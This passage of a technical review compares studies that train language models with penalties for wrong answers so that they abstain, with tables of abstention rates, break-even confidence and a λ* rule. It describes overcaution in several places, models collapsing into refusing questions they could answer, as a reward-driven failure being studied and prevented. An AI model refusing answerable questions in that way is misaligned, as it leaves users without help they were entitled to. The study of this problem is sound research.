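| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 47.5 / 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 | 42.8 / 32.8 / 24.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 | 18.9 / 7.1 / 74.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 | 4.8 / 0.8 / 94.4 |
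| 10 | 91% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | abstained on 99.6% | abstained on 99.5% |

On mathematics, raising the penalty from zero to λ = 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and correct answers by only 0.9, although 1.4 of those 5.2 points were malformed responses, which the paper counts as wrong. The last increase, from λ = 5 to λ = 10, reduced wrong answers by 2.5 points and correct answers by 19, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Over the full range of penalties, conditional accuracy rose from 88.6% to 95.8%.

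Mohamadi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run using the same 2,538 mathematics problems they used to report results, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new problems. They acknowledge that a separate test set would have been cleaner. Their grader also marked some right answers wrong because of notation, such as a different typesetting command for a fraction. These made up between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong, depending on the penalty, so the true error rates are a little lower.

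The medical model declined far more questions than the mathematics model at the same penalties. At λ = 2, it declined 79% of MedMCQA questions, while the mathematics model declined 8% of its problems. The medical model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 50.1% with no penalty to 87.0% at λ = 5. But at λ = 5 it answered only 7% of questions, and its average score was 0.016 points per question, barely above the 0 it would have scored by declining them all.

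The prompts in the medical sweep stated the penalty, so the runs differed in both prompt and reward. To measure the effect of the prompt alone, Mohamadi and colleagues tested the model before any penalty training, changing only the stated penalty from 1 to 5. Its abstention rate on MedMCQA fell from 6.6% to 5.9%. Training with those two penalties produced abstention rates of 46% and 93%, so the higher abstention came from the training.

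The learned tendency to abstain also carried over to MedQA, but less strongly at λ = 1, where the model abstained on 24% of MedQA questions and 46% of MedMCQA questions. Of the questions it answered, it got 56.6% right on MedQA and 59.3% on MedMCQA. The difference in abstention is much larger than the difference in difficulty, since the model without a penalty scored about the same on both sets. At higher penalties, the results on the two sets were similar.

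### Scoring every model under every penalty

If each penalty produces the right behaviour for itself, then the model trained with a given penalty should score best when wrong answers cost that much. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by cross-evaluation. They took each finished model's rates of correct and wrong answers and calculated

score = share correct − λ · share wrong

for every penalty in the sweep, including those the model was not trained with. This needs no further training. The scores for mathematics are below, with the best in each column in bold. They come from a separate test with one response per problem, so they differ slightly from the rates given earlier.

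| Trained with | Scored at 0 | Scored at 1 | Scored at 2 | Scored at 5 | Scored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The model trained with λ equal to the penalty scores highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At a penalty of 2, it scores 0.004 below the model trained with λ = 1, and at 5, it scores 0.010 below the model trained with λ = 2. Both differences are effectively ties, since with 2,538 problems each score at a penalty of 5 has a standard error of about 0.03. When the rates are averaged over 16 responses, the model trained with λ = 1 scores highest at a penalty of 5.

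The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 are nearly interchangeable on this benchmark. Using the λ = 1 model for every penalty up to 5 would lose at most 0.013 points per problem. The choice matters at the extremes. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, the model trained without a penalty scores below zero, which is worse than refusing every problem. The λ = 10 model loses a quarter of a point per problem when wrong answers carry no penalty.

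On the logic puzzles, the best-scoring models are also those trained with penalties at or near the ones used for scoring, with one clear exception. At a scoring penalty of 20, the model trained with that penalty scores 0 because it abstains on every puzzle, while the model trained with λ = 10 scores 0.559. Training with the harsher penalty therefore failed to find a policy that scores much higher under that same penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that randomness in training and imperfect optimization explain why the matching model doesn't always score highest.

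The paper has no such table for the medical questions, but one can be calculated from its published rates. At a penalty of 1, the model trained with λ = 2 slightly outscores the one trained with λ = 1, by 0.107 to 0.100 on MedMCQA and by 0.119 to 0.100 on MedQA. Training with too low a penalty lowers the score much more here than in mathematics. At a penalty of 5, the model trained with λ = 1 averages −0.77 on MedMCQA, because it gets 22% of the questions wrong. The λ = 1 mathematics model gets only 6% wrong, so a higher penalty lowers its score less.

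### Using several penalties together

A developer can combine several such models. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a method they call cascading. They gave each question first to the model trained with λ = 10. If it abstained, they tried the models trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, stopping at the first answer. On the puzzles, cascading got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained without a penalty.

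On mathematics the gain was smaller. The full chain got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong with 1.58 queries per problem, while the penalty-free model alone got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong. A majority vote over 16 responses from the penalty-free model did better than the chain, with 91.1% right and 8.9% wrong, but used ten times as many queries. Stopping the chain before the last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model alone got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so at a penalty of 1 the four-model chain scores almost the same as that single model.

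When the λ = 1 model was allowed up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About 7% of its responses were then wrong or malformed. The abstention rate from a single response therefore overstates how many puzzles the model couldn't solve, because it could solve many of them in another attempt.

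### Comparing the sweeps

Converting every reward to its equivalent penalty makes the abstention rates comparable. A dash means that nobody tested that penalty or that the paper gives no exact rate.

| λ | Llama 8B, CRAG | Granite 2B, MedMCQA | Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | – | – | 0.0% | 0.1% | near 0% |
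| 0.33 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 0.6 | – | 7.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 24.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% | 46.2% | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| 1.86 | – | 100% | 41.0% | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | 78.9% | 8.2% | – |
| 3 | 33.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | 92.8% | 13.0% | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | 99.6% | 34.4% | about 33% |
| 20 | – | – | – | – | – | 100% |

In every column, abstention rose or stayed the same as the penalty increased. At λ = 1, abstention rates ranged from 6% to 78% across columns, and the models with more knowledge of their subject generally abstained less. A developer therefore can't take a penalty from one of these papers and expect the same abstention rate on another task.

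The three models tested on MedMCQA offer the closest comparison, but their results still differ. Granite and Qwen3-1.7B would each get about half the questions right if they answered every one, yet at λ = 1 Granite abstained on 78% and Qwen3-1.7B on 46%. Their setups differed in the training algorithm, the prompt, whether training updated all the parameters, and a short warm-up that only Qwen3-1.7B received. Granite's rate comes from about 100 questions, but the sampling error is too small to explain the 32-point gap.

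Penalties other than 1 are even harder to compare across papers, because Wei and colleagues and Jha and colleagues used GRPO with its division, while Mohamadi and colleagues left the division out. The division can shift the point at which training starts to favour abstention, so a penalty of 3 with the division may act like a smaller penalty without it.

Comparisons within a sweep avoid most of these problems and allow a rough check on the break-even formula. For example, raising λ from 1 to 3 moves the break-even confidence from 50% to 75%. An ideal model would then withdraw exactly those answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right, so between 50% and 75% of the withdrawn answers should be correct. The table estimates this percentage from the net change in correct and wrong answers between neighbouring runs.

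| Sweep | Change in λ | Break-even confidence | Answers withdrawn, as a share of all questions | Share of them correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, CRAG | 0 to 0.33 | 0% to 25% | 15.2% | 17% |
| Llama 8B, CRAG | 0.33 to 1 | 25% to 50% | 8.6% | 13% |
| Llama 8B, CRAG | 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% | 9.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 0 to 1 | 0% to 50% | 6.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 2.0% | 90% |
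| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 4.8% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 5 to 10 | 83% to 91% | 21.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 0 to 1 | 0% to 50% | 46.2% | 39% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 32.7% | 49% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 13.8% | 69% |

Seven of the ten shares fall within the predicted range, and an eighth misses it by about one point. The largest miss, on MATH between λ = 1 and λ = 2, involves only 2% of the responses. On CRAG, only 13% of the answers withdrawn between λ = 0.33 and λ = 1 were correct, so the model trained at λ = 0.33 was still attempting questions it should have declined even at its low threshold.

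The agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because neighbouring runs are separate models that may get different questions right, and some of the ranges are wide. Withdrawing answers at random would also give a result within the range in some rows, including the step from 1 to 3 on CRAG, where 74% of the earlier model's answers were correct.

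## Whether the model abstains question by question or refuses everything

A model abstains question by question if it declines the questions on which its chance of being right is below the break-even confidence and answers the others. Blanket refusal means abstaining on nearly every question, including those the model can answer. The abstention rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, the medical model that declined 93% of questions at λ = 5 was still choosing what to answer, since 87% of the answers it gave were correct.

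Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. At λ = 2, the break-even confidence is 67%. Answering every question earns −0.35 points on average, refusing every question earns 0, and answering only the easier half earns 0.35. Refusing everything is therefore worse than answering only the easier half but better than answering everything, so the average reward rises as training moves the model from answering everything to refusing everything.

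### Abstention on easy and hard puzzles

The Knights and Knaves runs give the clearest evidence of selective abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues classed about two-thirds of the puzzles as easy and one-third as hard, based on logical complexity. Models trained with moderate penalties abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. A model that refused at random would have declined both kinds equally often. Accuracy on the answered puzzles rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% at λ = 1 and above 99% at λ = 10.

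The abstention rates by difficulty are approximate. At λ = 1, the paper gives 10% for easy puzzles and 60% for hard ones, which implies about 27% overall, but the model abstained on 19.5% of the test puzzles. The researchers also assigned the difficulty labels in advance, whereas the break-even rule depends on the model's own success rate. A model could learn to decline anything that looks complicated, including puzzles it would have solved.

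The run at λ = 10 came close to the total refusal seen at λ = 20. Abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as the model learning where to abstain. The recovery does show that the model could still solve the easy puzzles when it was refusing them. But this was a single run, and stopping it at step 80 would have led to a report of blanket refusal.

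### A mathematics model that stopped answering

Bottman and Oblomkov tried to predict from one number whether a run ends in blanket refusal. Let p be the starting model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Answering everything earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is negative once λ exceeds

λ* = p / (1 − p).

λ* is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Answering everything earns more reward than refusing everything only when λ is below λ*. The rule therefore predicts that a model trained below λ* will keep answering, and that one trained above it will end up refusing everything unless its accuracy improves soon enough.

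They tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt asked for a final line with either a number or "I don't know". They trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, using 64 problems per step and eight responses to each. The starting model got 70.1% of its answers right, so λ* was 2.34. After 100 steps, they tested each model on 500 other problems. The starting model had declined to answer 2% of these.

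| λ | Multiple of λ* | Break-even confidence | Seeds | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, both models refused even the problems that the starting model had solved in all eight samples. Answering many of these problems would have earned more reward than refusing, because the starting model's success rate on them must have been above 90%, although eight successes aren't enough to prove this for any one problem.

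The run at 1.25 λ* shows why the rule needs its exception. Within 40 steps, training raised the model's accuracy on the problems it answered above the break-even confidence of 75%, so answering became the better choice while answers were still common. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving answers and spreading refusals. At 4 λ*, accuracy reached only 80% in one seed and 77% in the other, short of the required 90%. Answers disappeared from the training samples by step 80 in the first seed and by step 50 in the second.

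At λ = 0.59, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% within 40 steps in one seed and from 73% to 79% within 60 steps in the other. The model hardly abstained at this setting, so abstaining on hard problems, which can also raise accuracy, doesn't explain the increase.

On their artificial logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether improvement keeps a model giving risky answers. Their control, which they call a lottery, rewarded risky answers at random, at the starting model's success rate, so improving brought no extra reward. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the certain option initially had a higher average reward than the risky one. With real checking, five of the nine models kept giving risky answers and two had not settled on either option by the end. With the lottery, all nine stopped giving risky answers, so improvement did keep some of the checked models from stopping. Improvement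 probably explains the mathematics run too, but they did not show this because they ran no lottery for abstention.

None of the GSM8K models abstained very selectively; each mostly shifted towards answering or towards refusing across all problems. At λ = 2.93, the model declined 11% of the problems that the starting model had solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest. It was right to decline more of the harder problems, but it still answered 89% of them, and most of these had begun below the 75% break-even confidence. In the runs below λ*, the models also answered most of the problems whose starting success rate was under the break-even confidence.

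These are six short runs of one small model. No run used a value between 1.25 and 4 times λ*, so this model could start refusing everything anywhere in that range.

### How refusals spread from one question to another

A model has no separate setting for each question. An update that makes "I don't know" more likely on one question changes parameters that the model also uses on the others. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this with an approximation that holds for small steps. Let x_j be the log-odds of abstaining on question j, meaning the logarithm of the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering. One training step changes it by about

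Δx_j ≈ η · Σ_i P_i · K_ij.

Here η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the questions in the batch. P_i is the push towards abstaining that comes from the responses to question i, and K_ij measures how strongly an update on question i carries over to question j. Without GRPO's division, the average push is proportional, as before, to u_i(1 − u_i) · [λ(1 − p_i) − p_i], where u_i is the chance of abstaining on question i and p_i is the chance that an answer to it is correct.

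If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would learn whether to abstain on each question from its success rate on that question. If every update affected all questions equally, the model would shift toward abstaining on all of them or answering all of them, depending on the sum of the updates. That sum favours abstaining when the average success rate, weighted by u_i(1 − u_i), is below the break-even confidence, which is another form of the λ* rule.

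In the invented example with λ = 2, the bracket is 1.4 for a hard question and −0.7 for an easy one. With equal weights, their sum is positive, so the net effect favors abstaining. If the effect of training on each question carries over fully to the others, the model starts to refuse easy questions too, even though training on easy questions alone would make it abstain less.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured the carry-over on their logic task and on a task of finding bugs in programs, where the model must choose between two verdicts. Updates on one class of item, such as correct programs, affected verdicts on the other class 0.89 to 1.03 times as strongly as updates on that class itself, so the verdicts on both classes moved almost together. They did not report this measurement for abstention.

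Che and colleagues provide the best causal evidence for abstention itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one to start an answer and the other to refuse. On 500 other questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, in all three seeds. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right.

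They repeated the runs without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, keeping everything else the same, including the random draws and the term that holds the model near its reference copy. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds, so the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions had caused the refusals on known ones. The mixture and the forced first token made collapse easy to produce, so these experiments are better evidence of its cause than of how often it occurs in ordinary training.

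The same formula may help explain the temporary spike on the puzzles. As the model comes to refuse a hard question almost every time, u(1 − u) shrinks, and so does that question's effect on training. Suppose the model in the invented example refuses 99% of the time on hard questions and 97% on easy ones. The hard questions then contribute 0.0099 × 1.4 = 0.014 and the easy ones 0.0291 × −0.7 = −0.020, so the total is negative and training moves the model back towards answering. This requires the model to refuse hard questions more often than easy ones already, and to answer easy ones often enough for training to sample those answers. Bottman and Oblomkov propose their race as another explanation, and both could have contributed.

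### Why training rarely leaves total refusal

When all eight responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from, so a model that refuses everything can recover only through an occasional answer. With the 512-response batches used for the GSM8K runs, a model that answers once in 10,000 responses produces an answer in only about one training step in twenty.

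Many training setups penalise drift from the reference copy, but Che and colleagues show that this penalty barely helps bring a refusing model back to answering. If a is the probability of answering, the pull towards the reference is proportional to a(1 − a) times the distance between the two models in log-odds. Suppose the reference answers 88% of the time. When the trained model answers half the time, the pull is about 0.5 in these units. When it answers once in 100,000 responses, the distance is nearly seven times as large, but the pull is about 0.0001. As the model answers less often, the pull weakens almost as fast as the reward signal.

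In the collapsed 1.5B models, the measured reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the drift penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The control model at the same step had a reward gradient of 108. None of the collapsed 1.5B models recovered in 8,000 steps.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B did recover from total refusal. Its median probability of answering known questions dropped within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0, with a mean of 0.65. So total refusal isn't always permanent, but the runs compared in the previous section lasted at most about 500 steps, which would be too short to recover after a similar delay.

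As a model refuses more questions, its average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, so the reward curve looks like progress even if the model is learning to refuse everything. An average clearly above 0 is better evidence that the model abstains question by question, because a model that refuses everything can't score above 0.

The same collapse occurs in tasks that don't test factual knowledge. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to cross a maze, with a safe square near the start as its way to abstain. Reaching the goal earned 1, reaching the safe square earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. With these rewards, the break-even confidence is c. At c = 0.4, the network learned within a few updates to head for the safe square every time, both with GRPO and with RLOO, a related method that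 omits GRPO's division step. Every maze had a route to the goal, so a competent network would never have needed the safe square.

Arora and colleagues saw the same thing with language models. Under RLOO and c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on all of its mathematics training problems. Qwen3-4B, trained to play Minesweeper with c = 0.5, stopped finishing games and only avoided mines. Arora and colleagues also prove that as a model settles on any one outcome, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others. Extra rewards for varied behaviour, a common way to keep a model exploring, did not help in the maze.

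### Testing the λ* rule on other published runs

The maze runs are consistent with the λ* rule. Arora and colleagues observe that RLOO can learn a useful policy when c is below the network's success rate, which is equivalent to λ < λ*. Under RLOO, the network ignored the safe square at c = 0.1, reached the goal some of the time at c = 0.2, and collapsed at every tested value from 0.3 up.

Other papers report enough data to check the rule, though none was designed to test it. The values of λ* below were calculated for this report from the starting model's right and wrong answers, except in the last two rows, which use the model trained without a penalty. That model is probably more accurate than the starting model, so the true λ* in those rows is probably lower. The two rows for answering from memory are averages over four test sets.

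| Model and questions | λ* | λ in training | Abstained after training | Accuracy when answering, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% | 48% → 50% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical | 0.9 | 1 | 78% | 48% → 71% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical | 0.9 | 1.86 | 100% | – |
| Qwen-3-4B, medical | 2.4 | 1.86 | 41% | 71% → 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts from memory | 0.6 | 1 | 49% | 38% → 60% |
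| Qwen2.5-7B, facts from memory | 0.4 | 1 | 69% | 27% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 1.1 | 3 | 34% | 53% → 76% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 1.0 | 5 | 93% | 50% → 87% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 7.8 | 10 | 34% | 89% → 96% |

Granite fits the rule well. It kept answering at a penalty below λ*, mostly refused just above λ*, and refused everything at twice λ*. Qwen-3-4B, trained below λ*, also kept answering most questions. The last five rows don't fit, because all five models were trained above λ* and none refused everything. Their remaining answers were much more accurate than before, except on MATH, where there was little room to improve.

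A penalty below λ* was therefore enough to avoid collapse in every row, but a penalty above it often didn't cause collapse. The knowledge-graph network of Godin and colleagues, described in the first section, refused almost everything at a penalty of 0.16, while a finished network's λ* would have been 0.33. This is probably not an exception, because the network started untrained and would rarely have found the right entity at that stage, so its λ* was probably close to zero.

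The results of the two TruthRL models that answered from memory need explaining, because these models had the same penalty and much the same algorithm as Granite at λ = 1. One possibility is that they were closer to the threshold than the table suggests. Training used only CRAG questions, on which Llama's λ* was 0.90, so the penalty was only 1.1 times that threshold. The GSM8K model avoided refusing everything with a penalty even further above its threshold, but it did so by getting better at mathematics, and TruthRL's training could hardly supply missing facts. With the binary reward, Llama's average accuracy from memory was 37% of the questions it answered, no better than before training.

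A more promising explanation is that factual questions differ from one another in ways the model can detect. A question about an obscure person may look unfamiliar from the start, whereas school mathematics problems look much alike. Training on facts the model doesn't know would then have less effect on how it handles facts it does know. Llama already abstained on some CRAG questions before training, so it may have had some basis for choosing when to abstain. Nobody has measured this effect in these models, so the explanation remains a guess.

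Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because documents or well-chosen questions gave answering a positive average reward, which removes one of their conditions for collapse. That is true of Llama with documents at λ = 1, but it can't apply to Llama on CRAG from memory, which began with more wrong answers than right ones. They also warn that a rising reward may only mean that a run is approaching total refusal. That doesn't fit the two models, which averaged about 10 and 6 points per 100 questions, because total refusal scores 0.

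The CRAG run at λ = 3 is a bigger exception, with a penalty 2.7 times λ*. Better accuracy explains only part of it, because training with the binary reward raised accuracy to 60%, still below the break-even confidence of 75% at λ = 3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can weaken large penalties, may account for the rest. The division doesn't always prevent collapse, since Granite was also trained with it and collapsed.

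The same reward can also produce different results. *KARL* includes eight results for TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with abstention rates from 8.2% to 83.0%. When the models did answer, they were right between 70% and 91% of the time, well above the 50% confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. The models that abstained most were probably declining many questions that they should have answered, but they were still choosing which ones to answer. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *KARL* found that a fixed ternary reward can lock in excessive abstention early in training.

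### Asking again after an abstention

On the puzzles, abstention did not depend only on the question, because the model usually answered when asked again after saying "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues call this repeated asking self-cascading. With up to 64 attempts, it cut the λ = 1 model's abstention rate from 19.5% to 0.5%, as described in the previous section.

These figures limit how many puzzles the model could have almost always declined. If it declined a puzzle 99% of the time, it would have about a 53% chance of declining on all 64 attempts. So at most about 1% of the puzzles can have had a refusal rate that high.

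About 79% of the extra answers were correct (15 of the 19 percentage points by which abstention fell), compared with 96% of the answers given at the first attempt. The lower rate is still well above the 50% break-even confidence. The model had often abstained at first because one line of reasoning failed on a puzzle that another would solve.

Abstention on the puzzles therefore looks better than it does from the rates by difficulty alone. A model that has reached a contradiction is right to say "I don't know", even if its average success rate on the puzzle is high, because the answer it would give at that point is probably wrong. The break-even confidence then applies to each attempt after the model has reasoned, and deciding whether to abstain on each attempt can earn more reward than making one fixed decision for each question.

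On mathematics, the question seems to matter more. The λ = 1 model averaged 1.43 queries per problem when allowed up to 16 tries, and reached 90.3% correct. Its average abstention rate was 6.1%. It would have averaged about 1.07 queries if every problem had that same rate, and about 1.92 if it always declined the same 6.1% of problems. The actual figure is a little under halfway between the two, so abstention depended on both the problem and the attempt.

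Passing a declined question to another model works in a similar way. The cascade described in the previous section reduced abstention on the puzzles from 33% to below 1%. Neither method could do much for missing facts, because a model that never learned someone's birthday can't work it out by trying another line of reasoning.

### Ways to prevent collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with conditions that favor answering and making them stricter once the model has improved. For abstention, that means training with a low penalty for wrong answers first and raising λ only when the new value is below p/(1 − p), where p is the model's current accuracy. The GSM8K model reached 79% accuracy at λ = 0.59, which would allow a penalty of up to about 3.8, so the 9.4 used in another run would still have been too high.

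This schedule was tested only on the logic task. On the harder version of that task, three models trained on the stricter terms from the start gave the honest verdict on 20–47% of the relevant problems after 160 steps. Three others, which started from a model first trained to produce valid answers, ended at 78–82%. If the schedule is used to train abstention, the first stage must not eliminate "I don't know", because the second stage would then have nothing to reinforce, so a low penalty is safer than none. At λ = 0.59, the GSM8K models still abstained on 1–3% of problems.

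Arora and colleagues change the quantity that training maximises. Instead of the average reward, their method, GracefulRL, uses

(1 − c) · log P(correct) + c · log(1 − P(wrong)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so losing all correct answers brings an extremely large penalty. The average reward penalizes losing the last few correct answers no more than losing any others.

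Leaving aside a small smoothing constant, GracefulRL gives each correct response in a group (1 − c) divided by the number of correct responses, plus c divided by the number of responses that are not wrong. An abstention gets only the second part, and a wrong answer gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average to get each response's advantage. For example, suppose c = 0.4 and a group has one correct answer, five abstentions and two wrong answers. Under the ordinary reward, without the division, each abstention has an advantage of 0.025, so the update slightly reinforces it. Under GracefulRL, the advantage is −0.058. At this value of c, GracefulRL reinforces abstention in a group with a correct answer only if more than 60% of the responses are wrong, so it stops doing so once abstentions become common.

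The method can't get a model that already refuses every question to start answering. If all eight sampled responses are abstentions, they get the same weight, and subtracting the average leaves zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The proof that the gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact objective, which can't be estimated from a sample without any answers.

The objective also makes the model less selective about which questions it answers. For a question with a fixed success rate p, the exact objective is highest when the model always answers if p is above the break-even confidence c, and answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p) if p is below it. At c = 0.8, the model would answer a question with a 50% success rate 40% of the time, even though answering it loses reward on average. The sampled version, however, pushes the model towards complete refusal when a group contains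 no correct answer.

In the mathematics setting where RLOO collapsed, the model trained with GracefulRL ended up answering 21% of the training problems correctly and declining 58%. A Qwen3-4B model trained across several values of c was also selective on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. When the prompt changed from the least cautious setting to the most cautious, c = 0.8, wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. At most two-thirds of the answers it gave at the cautious setting were therefore right, which is below the 80% break-even confidence, so it still answered some problems where declining would have had a higher expected reward.

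In Minesweeper at c = 0.5, GracefulRL, which has a fallback reward for playing safe, won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A related method without that reward won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines leads the model to positions from which it can still win. A question answered in a single step has no such intermediate positions, so this gain may not carry over to abstention.

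Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. Their model must answer every question and report its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. A program then withholds any answer whose confidence is below the break-even threshold. Because the model never refuses during training, it can't learn to refuse. In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of answerable questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and it reached 98% in one run with the 7B model. A small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs don't show that a model can state its confidence reliably in words.

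When developers know which questions have answers, they can also penalise unnecessary refusals directly. Bottman and Oblomkov cite *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), which adds such a penalty to keep a model from declaring every problem unsolvable. However, a problem may have a solution that a particular model cannot find.

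## Rewards that change with the question, the model's knowledge or the stated risk

A fixed ternary reward gives "I don't know" the same score whether or not the model could have answered, and it sets the same break-even confidence for every user. Several methods vary the reward instead, which requires extra information, such as which questions the model can answer, whether a question has an answer, or how serious a mistake would be.

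### Labels for what the model knows

Wei and colleagues tried a knowledge-enhanced variant of TruthRL that uses R-Tuning's out-of-knowledge labels, which stay fixed during training. On out-of-knowledge questions, an abstention earns +1 and any other response, even a correct answer, earns −1. All other questions use the ordinary binary or ternary reward.

The table gives the averages over the four test sets for Llama 3.1 8B with documents. The shares of correct answers and abstentions in the knowledge-enhanced rows are calculated from the published scores.

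| Reward | Truthfulness score | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.5 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Binary, knowledge-enhanced | 11.7 | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
| Ternary | 25.6 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Ternary, knowledge-enhanced | 23.2 | 42.1% | 18.9% | 39.0% |

The labels helped the binary reward because they gave the model some reason to abstain, but the model still gave twice as many wrong answers as with the plain ternary reward. A single success in 256 attempts keeps a question off the out-of-knowledge list, and the binary reward then favours guessing on it.

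Adding the labels to the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and did not reduce wrong answers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports them. If a group on an out-of-knowledge question contains only abstentions and wrong answers, it has two reward values, so after dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or 1. The labels change the update only when the group contains a correct answer, and then they suppress that answer. They therefore have no effect while they are accurate and do harm once the model has learned to answer the question. The average difference of 2.4 points in truthfulness could still be due to chance, although the score on CRAG, the training benchmark, fell by 4.5 points.

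Xu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) in 2024, before TruthRL, which used it as a baseline. TruthRL's fixed ternary reward gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF in all four settings. With documents, Llama trained with RLKF answered 37.0% of questions correctly and 35.4% incorrectly.

### Estimates taken from the model's own answers

One way to avoid stale labels is to estimate the model's knowledge from the group of responses it has just written. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. It computes the advantages from TruthRL's usual rewards, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage. In the birthday group with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, p̂ is one third, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If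 every attempt had been correct, the method would have subtracted 1.

This needs no extra labels, but it adds little information. With TruthRL's rewards, an abstention already has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and the added term has the same sign. The term therefore leaves the break-even confidence at 50% and changes only how strongly training encourages or discourages abstention.

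In an earlier version, Pan and colleagues put the same quantity into the reward itself. On a hard question, this raises the group's average reward, which weakens the reinforcement of a rare correct answer. Compared with the fixed reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the F1 score for abstention rose by only 0.15. This F1 score combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

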